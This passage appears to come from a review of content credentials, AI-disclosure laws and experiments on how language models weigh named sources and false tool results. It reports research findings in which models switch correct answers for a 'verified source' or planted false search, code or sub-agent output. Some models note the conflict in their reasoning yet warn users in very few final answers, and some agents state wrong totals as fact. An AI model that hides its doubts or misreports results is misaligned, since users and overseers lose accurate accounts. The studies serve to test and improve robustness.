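| TikTok | An AI label, after the user turned on disclosure |
| YouTube | An AI label, after the user chose to add one |

On four of the five platforms, the label depended on the honesty of the person posting, which a signed record was supposed to make unnecessary. The test used one image on one occasion, so it illustrates how platforms vary but isn't an audit. It also doesn't show whether the four platforms had deleted the credential or kept it without displaying it. Platforms can change quickly, and they may treat photographs, videos and AI images differently.

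YouTube does display some credentials. Buchanan uploaded a forged video to accompany his forged photograph, and YouTube labeled the video "captured with a camera" in its description panel. Google appears to have removed that label within hours or days of his article. Automatic display informs viewers when the record is accurate, but it also spreads false records.

Messaging apps have begun to show credentials too. Sood (2026), in *Google Messages just made it easier to spot AI-edited photos*, reported in September that Android users of Google Messages could press and hold a picture, tap "Info" and look for a section on how it was made. Sood stresses that the feature won't tell users whether a picture is real or fake. Users also have to be suspicious enough to look.

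There is little public evidence on whether AI agents read credentials. An agent's software often converts a picture into a form the model can process, and a credential attached to the file will not reach the model unless the software extracts it first. An agent may also work from a screenshot of a web page, and the screenshot does not contain the credentials of the pictures on the page. The pharmacy's agent could therefore miss a valid credential on the photograph of the vial and describe it as unverified.

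If the software does extract the credential, it should tell the agent not only whether the credential is valid but also the signer's name, the assertions, the date, the security rating and whether anyone checked for revocation. An agent that reads "signed by a phone's camera app, not checked for revocation" can at least see what is missing.

### What the disclosure laws require

Lawmakers in the European Union and California have required AI companies to disclose when content is synthetic. These rules concern where content came from, not whether it is accurate, so a correct dosage chart drawn by AI would need a mark, but a photograph of a misprinted chart would not.

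Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of generative AI to mark synthetic sound, images, video and text in a form that machines can read, so that others can detect it as generated or manipulated. The duty applies as far as is technically feasible. Breaches can bring fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. California's SB 942, the AI Transparency Act, sets separate duties for AI companies, large platforms and makers of recording devices. Young and colleagues gave the following dates in January 2026, when California was still amending its law:

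| Start | Who | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| August 2026 | Providers of generative AI in the EU | Mark synthetic content in machine-readable form |
| August 2026 | Providers of generative AI in California | Offer a visible label, add a hidden one with the provider, system version and date, and publish a detection tool |
| January 2027 | Large online platforms in California | Detect provenance data that meets recognised standards, keep it where feasible and let users inspect it |
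| January 2027 | Sites in California that host AI systems | Stop knowingly offering systems that do not add the required marks |
| January 2028 | Makers of cameras and recorders sold in California | Give users the option of adding provenance data |

In *How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI*, Masnick (2026) wrote in August that the EU rules had led Anthropic to watermark the text its models produce. Text is hard to watermark because paraphrasing can remove the watermark and short passages offer little room for one. An agent that finds no watermark in a message therefore learns little about whether a person wrote it.

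Masnick also objects that a simple "AI" label treats someone who used AI to improve their English the same as a fraudster. He passes on a privacy warning from WITNESS. A film-maker might enter her name, email address and country when she sets up editing software that supports C2PA. If she later sends footage of corporate wrongdoing to a reporter anonymously, the file could identify her. A source with good reason to hide may have to strip the credential, and an agent that distrusted every file without one would then discount that source's evidence.

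Young and colleagues criticise California's law on technical grounds. It calls for marks that are "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove" where feasible, but beginners can remove visible marks, and skilled attackers can remove hidden ones. The law also requires platforms to display provenance data that follows widely adopted standards. Young and colleagues worry that this could include the unsigned details, such as the date, that most cameras store with a photograph. Anyone can edit those details, so a platform that complied with the law might show a false date next to a genuine picture.

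## Experiments on how language models respond to named sources

To measure how much weight a language model gives to a source, researchers hold a claim fixed, usually a false one, and change only the source they attribute it to. The simplest measure is the adoption rate, the share of cases in which the model gives the false content as its answer. But some of those cases may be questions the model would have answered incorrectly anyway, so the override rate counts only questions that it answers correctly when it has not seen the false content. The researchers in these experiments wrote the source labels themselves, so a label such as "verified" did not mean that anything had been checked.

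### A wrong answer from a "verified source"

*Authority Bias in Language Models* (Kumar and Chopra, September 2026) tested eight models on trivia questions, which they answered in their own words. Each model answered with and without a note such as "According to the verified source, the answer is X", where X was wrong. In seven of the eight models, the note overturned between 45% and 88% of the answers that had been correct without it. Kumar and Chopra also attributed the same wrong answers to the user, with the words "I'm a domain expert and I'm pretty sure the answer is X".

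| Model | Override rate with a "verified source" | Effect of the user's claim, compared with the source's |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | 87.5% | 1% as large |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 82.9% | 75% as large |
| OLMo 2 32B | 82.8% | Similar |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 65.4% | 26% as large |
| Gemma 4 26B | 62.9% | 19% as large |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 44.9% | 85% as large |
| GPT-5.4 | 44.7% | None |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.6% | Neither had an effect |

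The difference was largest for Grok, whose share of wrong answers rose by 79.6 percentage points with the source note and by 0.8 with the user's claim. AI companies train their models to avoid sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users' mistakes. The results for Grok and GPT-5.4 fit the idea that this training taught the models to resist false claims from users but not from sources.

Part of the gap may come from the wording, since the user is only "pretty sure" and the source is "verified". Kumar and Chopra varied the wording of the source note for the five open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. In each model, a hedged suggestion changed the fewest answers and a "verified source" changed the most.

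Gemini 3.1 Pro is a real exception, because the same prompts led all the other models to change answers. It answered about 97% of the questions correctly without a note, so it may have had firmer knowledge. But GPT-5.4 and Grok answered more than 90% correctly and still switched often. Kumar and Chopra's software also failed to extract an answer from about 23% of Gemini's responses, compared with less than 9% for any other model, and the 0.6% figure excludes those responses. An agent needs to act on true notes as well as resist false ones, and a model that ignored every note would score perfectly here but miss every true recall.

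### Sources and users inside the model

Kumar and Chopra then tested whether a model handles sources and users in the same way internally. As a model processes text, it represents each piece as a long list of numbers called activations. Researchers can average the activations over many prompts with a source note, then subtract the average for prompts without one. The result is a "direction", the pattern that a source note typically adds. Researchers can remove that pattern from the activations without changing the prompt. If the model then stops following the note, its answer depended on the pattern.

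Kumar and Chopra computed one direction for source notes and another for users' claims, then removed each direction from both kinds of prompt. The table gives the percentage-point change in the rate of wrong answers.

| Model | Direction removed | Prompts with a source note | Prompts with a user's claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 | Source | −69.6 | −16.8 |
| Qwen 3.5 | User | −10.8 | −41.6 |
| GPT-OSS | Source | −77.5 | +8.4 |
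| GPT-OSS | User | −9.4 | −16.1 |
| OLMo 3.1 | Source | −64.3 | −37.2 |
| OLMo 3.1 | User | 0.0 | −33.8 |

In GPT-OSS, removing the source direction nearly eliminated deference to sources but slightly increased agreement with users. If a single mechanism produced both kinds of agreement, removing either direction should have reduced both. The mechanisms are only partly separate, however, because in OLMo 3.1, removing the source direction reduced agreement with users about as much as removing the user direction did.

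The two directions are also nearly parallel, with a cosine similarity of 0.90 to 0.99, where 1 would mean identical directions. Kumar and Chopra suggest that most of each direction encodes the fact that someone endorsed an answer, and a small remainder encodes who it was. They offer this as an interpretation because their experiments did not isolate the shared part.

To deal with the difference in wording, another test quoted the same claim in each prompt and named the speaker as either "a verified expert source" or "the user". Kumar and Chopra then changed only the part of the activations that distinguishes the two speakers. Shifting a source prompt towards the user pattern closed 55% to 61% of the gap between the two speakers' influence, and shifting a user prompt the other way increased agreement with the user. This evidence is stronger than that from the removal experiment because they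 fixed their settings before testing on new questions. In the removal experiment, they picked the settings that worked best, which may exaggerate the effects.

The evidence for separate handling comes from three models. In OLMo 2, removing a direction for the model's general assistant persona reduced deference to sources just as much, so the cause of the effect was unclear. The method had no reliable effect in Gemma 4. Outsiders cannot examine the activations of closed models such as GPT-5.4. Still, the results give developers a good reason to test for both faults, because a model that resists a pharmacist's mistaken claim about a batch may accept the same claim from a document.

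### An expert, a majority and a stated success rate

*When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (Ravikiran and Vohra, September 2026) tested four models' responses to several kinds of source. The models answered 5,000 multiple-choice questions, a thousand each in English, Hindi, Bengali, Tamil and Telugu. Each question came in eleven versions, either with no added sentence or with one such as "A subject expert chose option X". Some versions instead gave the source's success rate, as in "A source that is correct 90% of the time chose option X". Every misleading version of a question pointed to the same wrong option. Across 220,000 outputs, the override rate was 41.1% for an expert and 12.5% for "most people who saw this question".

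| Source of the wrong answer | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemma 4 31B | GPT-5.4 | Qwen3 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject expert | 37.0% | 66.0% | 17.0% | 37.0% |
| Majority | 12.9% | 9.1% | 9.1% | 20.4% |
| Student | 5.4% | 14.5% | 7.4% | 34.7% |
| Another AI assistant | 1.3% | 11.1% | 7.0% | 18.1% |
| Source correct 20% of the time | 2.6% | 1.3% | 7.4% | 27.3% |
| Source correct 50% of the time | 2.1% | 8.8% | 7.0% | 28.2% |
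| Source correct 90% of the time | 20.3% | 58.6% | 9.6% | 25.9% |

Gemma responded strongly to the stated success rate, and Claude responded mainly to the 90% figure. GPT-5.4 and Qwen hardly distinguished between a source that is right 20% of the time and one that is right 90% of the time. GPT-5.4 seems to have given the 90% source too little weight. It answered only 46% of the questions correctly by itself, so that source should often have changed its answer. Qwen seems to have given the 20% source too much weight and the 90% source too little.

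The smallest rates in the table are hard to interpret because any change to a prompt can change a model's answer, and Ravikiran and Vohra did not report how often an irrelevant sentence led a model to the same wrong option. They also turned off extended reasoning, which agents often use.

Ravikiran and Vohra stress that following an expert who turns out to be wrong is not necessarily irrational. The models' accuracy was 84.9% when the expert chose the right option, 30.0% when the expert chose the wrong one, and 49.9% with an irrelevant sentence instead. At those rates, deferring would improve overall accuracy if the expert was right more than about 36% of the time. An experiment in which the experts are mostly wrong makes deference look worse than it would be with real experts.

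Override rates also depend heavily on the set-up. GPT-5.4 abandoned 44.7% of its correct answers for Kumar and Chopra's "verified source" but 17.0% for Ravikiran and Vohra's expert. The two experiments used different questions, wording and answer formats, so neither figure describes GPT-5.4 in general. The language of the questions may matter too. Claude's override rate, averaged over the expert, majority, student and AI notes, was 3.8% in English and 24.0% in Tamil, but the Tamil questions were not translations of the English ones and may have been harder.

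### Comparing a model's shift with Bayes' rule

Whether a switch was justified depends on how confident the model was beforehand, which an override rate doesn't measure. In October 2026, Guo and colleagues addressed this by measuring log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds. Under Bayes' rule, evidence multiplies the odds by a likelihood ratio, which adds the ratio's logarithm to the log-odds. The same evidence therefore produces the same shift whatever the starting confidence. A shift of 0.7 roughly doubles the odds, and a shift of 2.3 multiplies them by about ten.

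Three small models, Qwen 3.5 2B, Gemma 4 E2B and SmolLM3 3B, each answered 800 multiple-choice questions. The researchers ran every question hundreds of times with and without a hint and counted how often the model chose the suggested option. The hints had the form "A professor thinks the answer is (X). What do you think?", with "my friend" or "my dog" replacing "a professor" in some versions.

A professor's hint raised the log-odds of the suggested option by 3.86 on average in Qwen and 3.42 in Gemma. A dog's hint raised them by 2.40 and 2.08, about as much as a friend's. In Qwen, the dog's average effect would raise an option's probability from 25% to about 79%. One of Qwen's reasoning traces included the sentence "I must trust the Dog's intuition." The average shift in log-odds was roughly the same for any starting probability between 10% and 90%, so in that respect the models behaved as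 Bayes' rule requires.

The right size for these shifts is debatable, since a user who mentions a dog's opinion may be hinting at their own. Guo and colleagues therefore gave Qwen and Gemma a source with an exact description. It was a predictor that gives the correct answer with probability *r* and otherwise picks evenly among the three wrong options. If X is correct, the predictor names X with probability *r*. If X is wrong, it names X with probability (1 − *r*)/3. Dividing one by the other gives the likelihood ratio, so:

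*correct shift = log(3r / (1 − r))*

At *r* = 25%, the predictor is no better than a random guess. It names X equally often whether X is right or wrong, so the correct shift is zero for every question and every level of prior confidence. A positive average shift is therefore an error, even if the suggested answer happens to be right. Below 25%, a prediction of X is evidence against X, and the shift should be negative.

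| Declared accuracy | Correct shift | Qwen 3.5 2B | Gemma 4 E2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | −∞ | +2.00 | +1.72 |
| 5% | −1.85 | +2.53 | +1.52 |
| 25% | 0 | +2.70 | +1.59 |
| 50% | +1.10 | +2.89 | +1.61 |
| 75% | +2.20 | +3.30 | +1.68 |
| 95% | +4.04 | +3.99 | +1.91 |
| 99% | +5.69 | +4.31 | +1.95 |

For a predictor no better than chance, Qwen multiplied the odds by about 15 and Gemma by about 5. Both models also shifted the odds too little for the best predictors. Gemma's shift was too large up to 50% accuracy and too small from 75% upwards. Qwen's was almost exactly right at 95%, but mainly because its shift barely changed with accuracy and happened to match the correct value there.

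Both models lowered the odds of an answer when the hint explicitly rejected it. When the professor thought the answer was *not* X, the log-odds of X fell by 3.1 in Qwen and 1.5 in Gemma. But the models failed to infer that a very inaccurate predictor's choice is probably wrong. Even when the prompt attributed the hint to "a malicious actor trying to mislead you", the log-odds of the hinted answer rose by about 0.44 in both models, which multiplies the odds by about 1.6.

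Training may have produced this pattern in the models. Guo and colleagues built a much smaller artificial model and rewarded it for choosing the hinted answer, whatever the source. The model then began to follow a source that carried no information. This shows that such rewards could produce the pattern, but not that they did so in Qwen or Gemma.

The three language models have only two to four billion parameters, because running larger ones hundreds of times per question would have cost too much. Some larger models seem to do better, but size alone does not solve the problem. In Ravikiran and Vohra's experiment, the 31-billion-parameter Gemma almost never followed a source that was correct 20% of the time, while the 32-billion-parameter Qwen followed it in 27% of cases.

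### Real differences between news outlets

An agent that searches the web usually sees an outlet's name but no statement of how accurate the outlet is. In *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026) tested in July whether models give more weight to more reliable outlets. They used 13 models from 2025 or earlier, ranging from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5 and including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

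Each trial began with a question that had a numerical answer, such as what percentage of Americans viewed God as a judge in 1973. The researchers then told the model that a news site had given a figure, and asked for an updated answer. The figure was the true value, or a third, half, double or triple that value. The 132 sites varied in popularity and reliability. The researchers measured reliability with a score that combines several sets of expert ratings. They assigned figures to sites at random and ran about 670,000 trials.

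A model that used reliability would change its answer more for a reliable site than for an unreliable one. The correlation between the size of the change and the site's reliability was between 0.02 and 0.06 in every model, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. This measure combines questions whose answers differ enormously in size, which could hide an effect. But even on the same question, the more reliable of two sites produced the larger change in only 51% or 52% of pairs, when chance would give 50%. The size of the change was slightly more correlated with a site's popularity (0.07 overall) than with its reliability (0.03).

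A model could fail this test by misjudging which sites are reliable, or by judging them well and then not using that judgement. To separate the two faults, Ashkinaze and colleagues asked the models to rate each site before answering again. The models' ratings correlated with the expert scores at 0.41, so their judgement was moderately good. The changes in their answers correlated with their own ratings at 0.46, so they only partly used that judgement. They probably use it even less in ordinary conversation, where nothing prompts them to rate the site.

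Ignoring the sites might also have been reasonable, because the models had only the user's word that a site had given the figure, and hearsay deserves less weight. Ashkinaze and colleagues therefore told GPT-4.1 Mini and GPT-5 Mini that they had searched the web and "verified" that the site gave the figure. The correlations stayed near zero, at 0.04 and 0.01. This prompt comes closer than any other in these studies to describing a valid signature. The outlet's reliability should count for more once the figure's origin is settled, but for these two models it did not.

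Larger and newer models were generally better at recognising when a figure would improve on their own answer. GPT-5 was the best of the 13 models at this, and it kept 92% of its correct answers when it saw a false figure. But it was no better than much older models at weighing sites by reliability.

The experiment shows that outlet reliability had almost no influence on the models, but it doesn't show how much influence it should have had. The expert scores rate news sites in general, and a site with misleading political coverage may still copy a World Bank statistic correctly, so the ideal correlation may be well below 1.

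### Preferences among outlets and kinds of source

In other experiments, Khan, Amani and colleagues (*In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, 2026) gave 12 models pairs of news stories with the same content but different outlet names, and asked which story had the higher journalistic standards. The larger models had strong preferences among outlets and largely agreed with each other, while the smallest had weak preferences.

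The preferences also affected choices among real articles. Khan and colleagues collected three articles on each of 3,855 events, one each from a left-leaning, a centrist and a right-leaning outlet. When they swapped the outlet names, the models' choices shifted noticeably towards the articles that now carried the favoured names. Asking the models not to be biased made little difference.

Some preferences make sense. When recommending readings, models chose the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 96% of comparisons for health papers, but in 19% for computer vision papers. Others are harder to defend. GPT-4.1 Nano chose Associated Press Fact Check in 80% of comparisons when it was labeled with its name, but in 53% when it was labeled with its X handle. Some models also treated an outlet's age differently depending on whether the prompt gave its years in operation or its founding date. Models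 gave similar treatment to names that looked alike, so Khan and colleagues warn that an impostor could benefit from choosing a name close to a trusted one.

*Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, January 2026) tested 13 open-weight models, all from 2025 or earlier, using invented facts and sources to remove the influence of real reputations. Each model saw two tables that disagreed about one detail of a fictional person, organisation or event, with each table attributed to a different source. The models favoured government agencies over newspapers, and newspapers over private individuals and social media accounts. They also favoured a table with any source over one labelled "No source available".

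The two tables were equally plausible, so the only honest answer was that the question could not be settled. When the researchers offered that option, most models still chose one of the two values most of the time.

### Repetition from the same source

Schuster and colleagues also tested whether repetition could overcome these preferences. They paired one table from a government agency with a conflicting table from social media, and presented the social media side in three ways.

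| How the social media claim appeared | Average shift towards it, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Two copies of the table, from two different accounts | 33.9 |
| Two copies of the table, both from the same account | 30.0 |
| One table that named two accounts | 6.2 |

With either form of repetition, all 13 models switched from the government's version to the one from social media. When both accounts appeared above a single table, the models continued to favour the government.

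The models therefore treated a second copy from the same account, which adds no evidence, almost like a report from a second account. They also gave two accounts very different weight depending on whether the accounts shared one table or had a table each, although the evidence was identical. The models seem to have responded to how many times the text appeared. In most models, even a repeated claim with no source outweighed a single claim with a named source.

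An agent could easily meet this problem. If three websites copy a recall notice that the manufacturer has since withdrawn, a search may give the model three copies of the notice and one up-to-date reply from the manufacturer. The models in this experiment chose between two answers without reasoning first, and a model that reasons might notice the duplication. Schuster and colleagues reduced the effect in one small model with extra training.

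### Why authority words outweigh real differences between outlets

Kumar and Chopra found that naming a "verified source" overturned up to 88% of correct answers, while Ashkinaze and colleagues found that the reliability of a real outlet hardly mattered. These results are compatible. Kumar and Chopra compared a source with no source to measure how much a model changes its answers on average, whereas Ashkinaze and colleagues compared sources with one another to measure whether it changes them more for more reliable ones. A model that followed every source equally would have a high override rate and no sensitivity to reliability. Guo and colleagues observed both patterns in the same experiment. Their models changed their answers a lot in response to every predictor, and only slightly more for accurate ones.

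The prompts also differ in how directly they indicate reliability. Phrases such as "verified source" and "subject expert" explicitly label the claim as trustworthy. When given an outlet's name, the model has to retrieve information about the outlet and then apply it to a question about something else. The correlations of 0.41 and 0.46 suggest that much of this information is lost at each step.

Models seem to recall a good deal about an outlet when the question is about the outlet itself. In *Brand-as-Memory*, Liao and Cao (2026) gave Qwen2.5-VL 7B, a model that reads images, screenshots of news articles in which only the newspaper's name changed, and asked whether the source was credible. The log-odds of "yes" ranged from +6.3 for *The New York Times* to −4.6 for the *National Enquirer*. These log-odds correlated at 0.88 with professional ratings, although this figure is imprecise because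 it is based on only eight outlets. Khan and colleagues likewise prompted the model to think about the outlet by asking about journalistic standards. They measured how strong the preferences were, not whether they matched the outlets' accuracy, so their results don't conflict with those of Ashkinaze and colleagues either.

A model's stated opinion of a source can contradict how it uses that source. Schuster and colleagues asked models directly which of two sources was more credible, then compared the answers with the models' choices between conflicting tables. In 38 of 195 comparisons, the two tests showed significant preferences in opposite directions.

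Models make better use of reliability when the evidence for it is in the prompt. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (Guan, 2026) showed six models a 20-week record of two people in a fictional village forecasting whether the river would rise or fall. One forecaster had been right 18 times and the other 10 times. All six models gave more credence to a new forecast from the better forecaster. The difference ranged from 15.5 points out of 100 for Llama 3.3 70B to 41.1 for Qwen 3.5 27B. If both outcomes were equally likely beforehand, and the records are taken at face value, the forecasts deserve 90% and 50% credence, a difference of 40 points. Qwen's difference was close to this, while Llama gave the record too little weight.

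This suggests that the word "verified" beside a reply could influence the pharmacy's agent more than whether the reply came from the manufacturer or from a wholesaler with a poor record. No study has yet tested this directly by giving the same model the same false claim from a "verified source", a reliable outlet and an unreliable one. The existing results come from different models, and most of those that Ashkinaze and colleagues tested are older than Kumar and Chopra's, so some of the contrast may reflect changes in the models.

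## Experiments on agents whose tools return false results

In the experiments on named sources, researchers wrote a false claim into the prompt and attributed it to somebody. Agents also often get false content from tools they call. To study this, researchers let an agent call a working tool and alter the reply before the agent reads it. The altered reply has the right format and no error message. The pharmacy's agent is in the same position when the recall service looks up the wrong batch and returns "yes", except that the service's reply is signed.

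### False answers from search, sub-agents and code

In September, Yang, Song and colleagues tested 14 models with three tools (*Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, 2026). In the search task, agents searched the web to answer 418 factual questions, and another model rewrote the search results to support a false answer. In the sub-agent task, agents had to summarise papers and novels, and a second AI agent gave them a short summary of each that contained one false claim. In the code task, agents ran Python programs to solve 300 arithmetic problems, and the researchers multiplied or divided every number in the output by a fixed factor.

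The researchers also varied how wrong the content was. An item counted towards the override rate if the model had answered it correctly in at least two of three attempts without the tool.

| False content | Adoption rate | Override rate |
|---|---|---|
| Search: a plausible answer, such as a former German chancellor for the current one | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| Search: the answer to an unrelated question, such as "11" for the chancellor | 12.6% | 6.6% |
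| Search: an invented name or an absurd number | 36.9% | 26.8% |
| Sub-agent: a false claim in place of a main claim | 40.1% | 26.8% |
| Sub-agent: a false claim added to the true ones | 27.3% | 19.9% |
| Code: a result wrong by a factor of up to 2 | 35.5% | 33.5% |
| Code: a result wrong by a factor of about 2 to 101 | 24.5% | 22.7% |

Agents adopted invented names and absurd numbers about three times as often as answers to unrelated questions. An invented name is still the right type of answer to "Who is the chancellor?", so the agents may have checked an answer's type more than its credibility. In the code task, half of the altered results also had the wrong sign. When results were off by a factor of up to 2, agents adopted 14.7% of those with the wrong sign and 56.3% of those with the right sign. They adopted 13.0% of false sums but 57.1% of false logarithms, which are much harder to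 check by estimation.

No model resisted false results from all three tools. Muse Glimmer 30B adopted only 4.9% of the false calculations in the milder code condition, but 67.7% of the plausible false search answers. Larger models generally did better, though not with every tool. Yang and colleagues also gave 90 of the search questions to GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6. These four adopted 49% to 59% of the plausible false answers and had override rates of 33.3% to 40.0%. The sample was small, so the true override rate for Claude Sonnet 5, for example, could be from about 14% to 55%.

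### When following the tool is reasonable

As with the experts in Ravikiran and Vohra's experiment, deferring to a tool that turns out to be wrong can still be reasonable. GPT-5.4 mini solved 93.1% of the arithmetic problems without a tool. An agent that always trusted the code executor would do better than that if the executor was wrong less than 6.9% of the time, and a real Python interpreter almost never miscalculates. In the experiment on agents, every result the tool returned was false. The prompt also told the agents to "Use the tool to solve the problem", so some of them may have just been following instructions.

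In all three tasks, the researchers chose how often the tools were wrong, so the results cannot show how often real search engines, sub-agents or databases return false content. Without that figure, nobody can use an override rate of 56.4% to estimate how many mistakes would occur in ordinary use.

A clearer sign of poor judgement in the search experiment is that the agents overrode their memory almost as often for facts that never change (53.9%) as for facts that change quickly (56.1%). Search results deserve more weight when a fact changes often, because the agent's memory may be out of date, but memory deserves more weight when the fact can never change. All 14 models knew that Laika was the first animal to orbit the Earth, yet several switched to a monkey called Albert II after searching. The altered results never gave the true answer, though, and further searches generally supported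 the false one, so the agents had only their own memory to set against apparent agreement among several websites.

An agent that delegates reading has even less evidence to check the answer against. In a further test, agents used a sub-agent's report to answer multiple-choice questions about long documents, and adopted the report's false claim in 94.7% of cases. The override rate of 91.9% is hard to interpret because many of the correct answers that the agents abandoned were probably lucky guesses. Without the report, they answered only 40% of the questions correctly, and guessing among the four options would give 25%.

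Six of the models also received the same false content as ordinary text from the user. For search results and summaries, this made little difference. For calculations, adoption of the false result fell from 40.2% with the code executor to 1.8% when the user stated the number. The prompts differed in other ways, including whether the model had a tool, so the gap does not isolate the effect of the tool. But a model that passes a test with false numbers in the prompt can still fail when the same numbers come from a program it has run.

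### Doubts that the user never sees

Some agents questioned the false content before adopting it. Yang and colleagues examined the runs in which two Qwen models, which provide their full reasoning, adopted a false calculation. The smaller model's reasoning mentioned a conflict in 88% of those runs and the correct value in 73%. For the larger model, the figures were 96% and 64%. The two models warned the user in only 12 of their 528 final answers.

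Across all 14 models, 4.2% of the final answers that adopted false search results or calculations included a warning. Most of those warnings came from Muse Glimmer, which warned users in about half of the search runs where it adopted false content. Among the other 13 models, the figure was 1.5%.

The rates of doubt are less certain than the rates of warning, because a "conflict" could be a remark about rounding or formatting, and the GPT and Gemini models provide only summaries of their reasoning, which may leave doubts out. In some cases, failing to warn the user matters more than adopting the false result. If the pharmacy's agent asks about batch 4417, notices that the reply names batch 4471, and tells the pharmacist only that the batch is under recall, the pharmacist has no reason to check again.

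### Explicit errors and silent ones

A recall service that has broken down usually times out or returns an error code, but one that reads a faulty database entry returns an answer that looks normal. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) compared how agents respond to these two situations. Six models from the Claude, DeepSeek and Qwen families carried out 24 simulated tasks, such as booking travel and trading shares. In most trials, one tool call went wrong once. The call timed out, the tool was missing, it rejected a parameter name, or it returned a plausible wrong value, such as a number changed by 20% to 60% or a list with one item missing.

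Another model, which was not told whether anything had gone wrong, then read the agent's next message and judged whether the agent had treated the reply as a problem.

| What the tool returned | Trials in which the agent treated it as a problem |
|---|---|
| An explicit error | 91.3% |
| A plausible wrong value | 58.8% |
| A normal reply | 26.8% |

The last row is the baseline for interpreting the others. Agents complained about 58.8% of silently wrong replies, but they also complained about 26.8% of normal replies, so they would have made some of those complaints anyway. A complaint is about 2.2 times as likely after a silent error as after a normal reply (58.8/26.8). If one reply in a hundred is silently wrong, a complaint raises the probability of an error from 1% to about 2%. The baseline also measures excessive distrust, since an agent that investigated whenever it complained would investigate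 more than a quarter of its sound replies.

These rates depend on a model's judgement of what the agents wrote, so an agent that noticed an error but didn't mention it counted as not noticing. Kraishan labelled a sample of trials by hand and agreed with the model on 86% of them.

That may explain why the reasoning versions of Kraishan's models treated faults as problems 9.3 percentage points less often than the ordinary versions. This was surprising because reasoning helped in other experiments. In Yang and colleagues' tests, for example, the reasoning versions of two Qwen models adopted fewer plausible false results from all three tools. Reasoning models might have doubts that they leave out of their messages, as the Qwen models did. Kraishan also compared only three pairs of models, and one of the reasoning models sometimes wrote out its tool calls as text, so they never ran.

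Silent errors did little damage to the tasks. In 60.4% of trials with a wrong value, the simulated environment ended in the same state as in a fault-free run, while two fault-free runs matched each other 63.3% of the time. The fault changed only what the agent read, and later calls worked normally. The harm would mostly appear in what the agent told the user.

In November, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) looked at those final answers in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*. Four agents worked with real files and databases in 2,100 runs that included a fault.

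| Fault | Correct answer | Wrong answer stated as fact | No answer, or a report of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incomplete but plausible data | 39.5% | 38.3% | 22.2% |
| Timeout | 60.0% | 14.7% | 25.3% |
| Access refused | 6.6% | 15.3% | 78.1% |

In one run, a tool returned half the rows of a sales table, and the agent reported total revenue of $32,000 instead of $48,750. Kaynar and colleagues call such answers fabricated, which is harsh for an agent that correctly added up the rows it received, but the user still gets a wrong total. The 38.3% figure probably understates the problem, because the fault left the data unchanged in 84 of the 307 runs where it occurred.

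Refused access may also be harder to recover from, so the researchers ran a second test that changed only the content of the reply. Agents gave wrong answers in 35.2% of runs when the reply contained misleading partial data, compared with 16.0% when it was an explicit refusal at the same point. When the researchers removed the agents' step-by-step reasoning from the main experiment, wrong answers after incomplete data rose from 38% to 52%. For the pharmacy, this suggests that a recall list cut off after its first page may be more dangerous than a service that is down. The agent would probably report the outage, but it might take the short list as evidence that the batch is safe.

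### When a tool is worse than no tool

A tool that is sometimes wrong may still be worth using. To find out when it stops being useful, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blindly Trust It*, compared accurate replies, misleading replies and replies with no information, keeping the agent's prompt and available actions the same. In the table, the score for multi-step questions measures how closely the answer's wording matches that of the correct answer. The other scores are percentages of correct answers. The last column, calculated from the other three, shows what share of questions would need to get misleading replies for the agent to do equally well without the tool's information.

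| Model and task | Accurate replies | No information | Misleading replies | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, multi-step questions | 44.8 | 22.3 | 4.7 | 56% |
| GPT-4o, multi-step questions | 65.8 | 52.7 | 2.8 | 21% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, fact-checking | 84.2 | 67.1 | 11.0 | 23% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, word problems with a calculator | 83.0 | 52.0 | 14.0 | 45% |

In all four cases, the agent did far worse with misleading replies than with none. GPT-4o reached its break-even point sooner than Qwen on the same questions because it could answer more of them without help, so it had less to gain from the tool and more to lose. Wang and Vemuri (2026) describe a similar harm in *When the Tool Decides*. They gave agents a graph neural network, a program that classifies items partly by their links to other items. The agents accepted almost all of its output, and stronger models accepted even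 more of it, even though they had better alternatives.

However, most of the misleading replies to multi-step questions were paragraphs about something other than what the agent had searched for, so the scores on those questions do not measure belief in false statements. GPT-4o used an average of 7.8 of its 8 permitted steps in this condition, so it may often have run out of steps while looking for something useful. The calculator test is closer to a false recall reply, because the calculator returned definite wrong numbers, typically about 10% off. Zhang and colleagues describe this test, which used 100 problems and one model, as a pilot.

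Their results also suggest that a single misleading reply is much less harmful than a series of them. When only the first search returned misleading results, Qwen scored 39.1, close to the 44.8 it scored with accurate replies throughout. Runs in which Qwen2.5 used more cautious language at the first step were more likely to fail. Expressing doubt did not protect the agent in the Qwen runs that Yang and colleagues examined either. All the models in this study date from 2024, and newer ones may recover better.

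### Tool results compared with plain text

An agent might trust a tool result because of its content, or because it arrives in the format reserved for tool results. In August 2026, Bronder tried to separate these explanations in *Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?*, using Claude Opus 5. In each conversation, the model was asked for the colour code of an invented item and could answer AMBER, ORCHID, SABLE or ABSTAIN. Bronder wrote the tool call and its result into the conversation beforehand, so no tool ran during the trials.

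| Where the false code appeared | Trials in which the model gave that code |
|---|---|
| Nowhere | 0 of 24 |
| An earlier message from the assistant | 0 of 22, then 0 of 24 in a repeat |
| A tool result | 14 of 24, then 7 of 24 in a repeat |
| A tool result with extra details, marked "unchecked" | 15 of 24 |
| A tool result announced in advance | 57 of 60 |
| Plain text announced in advance | 60 of 60 |

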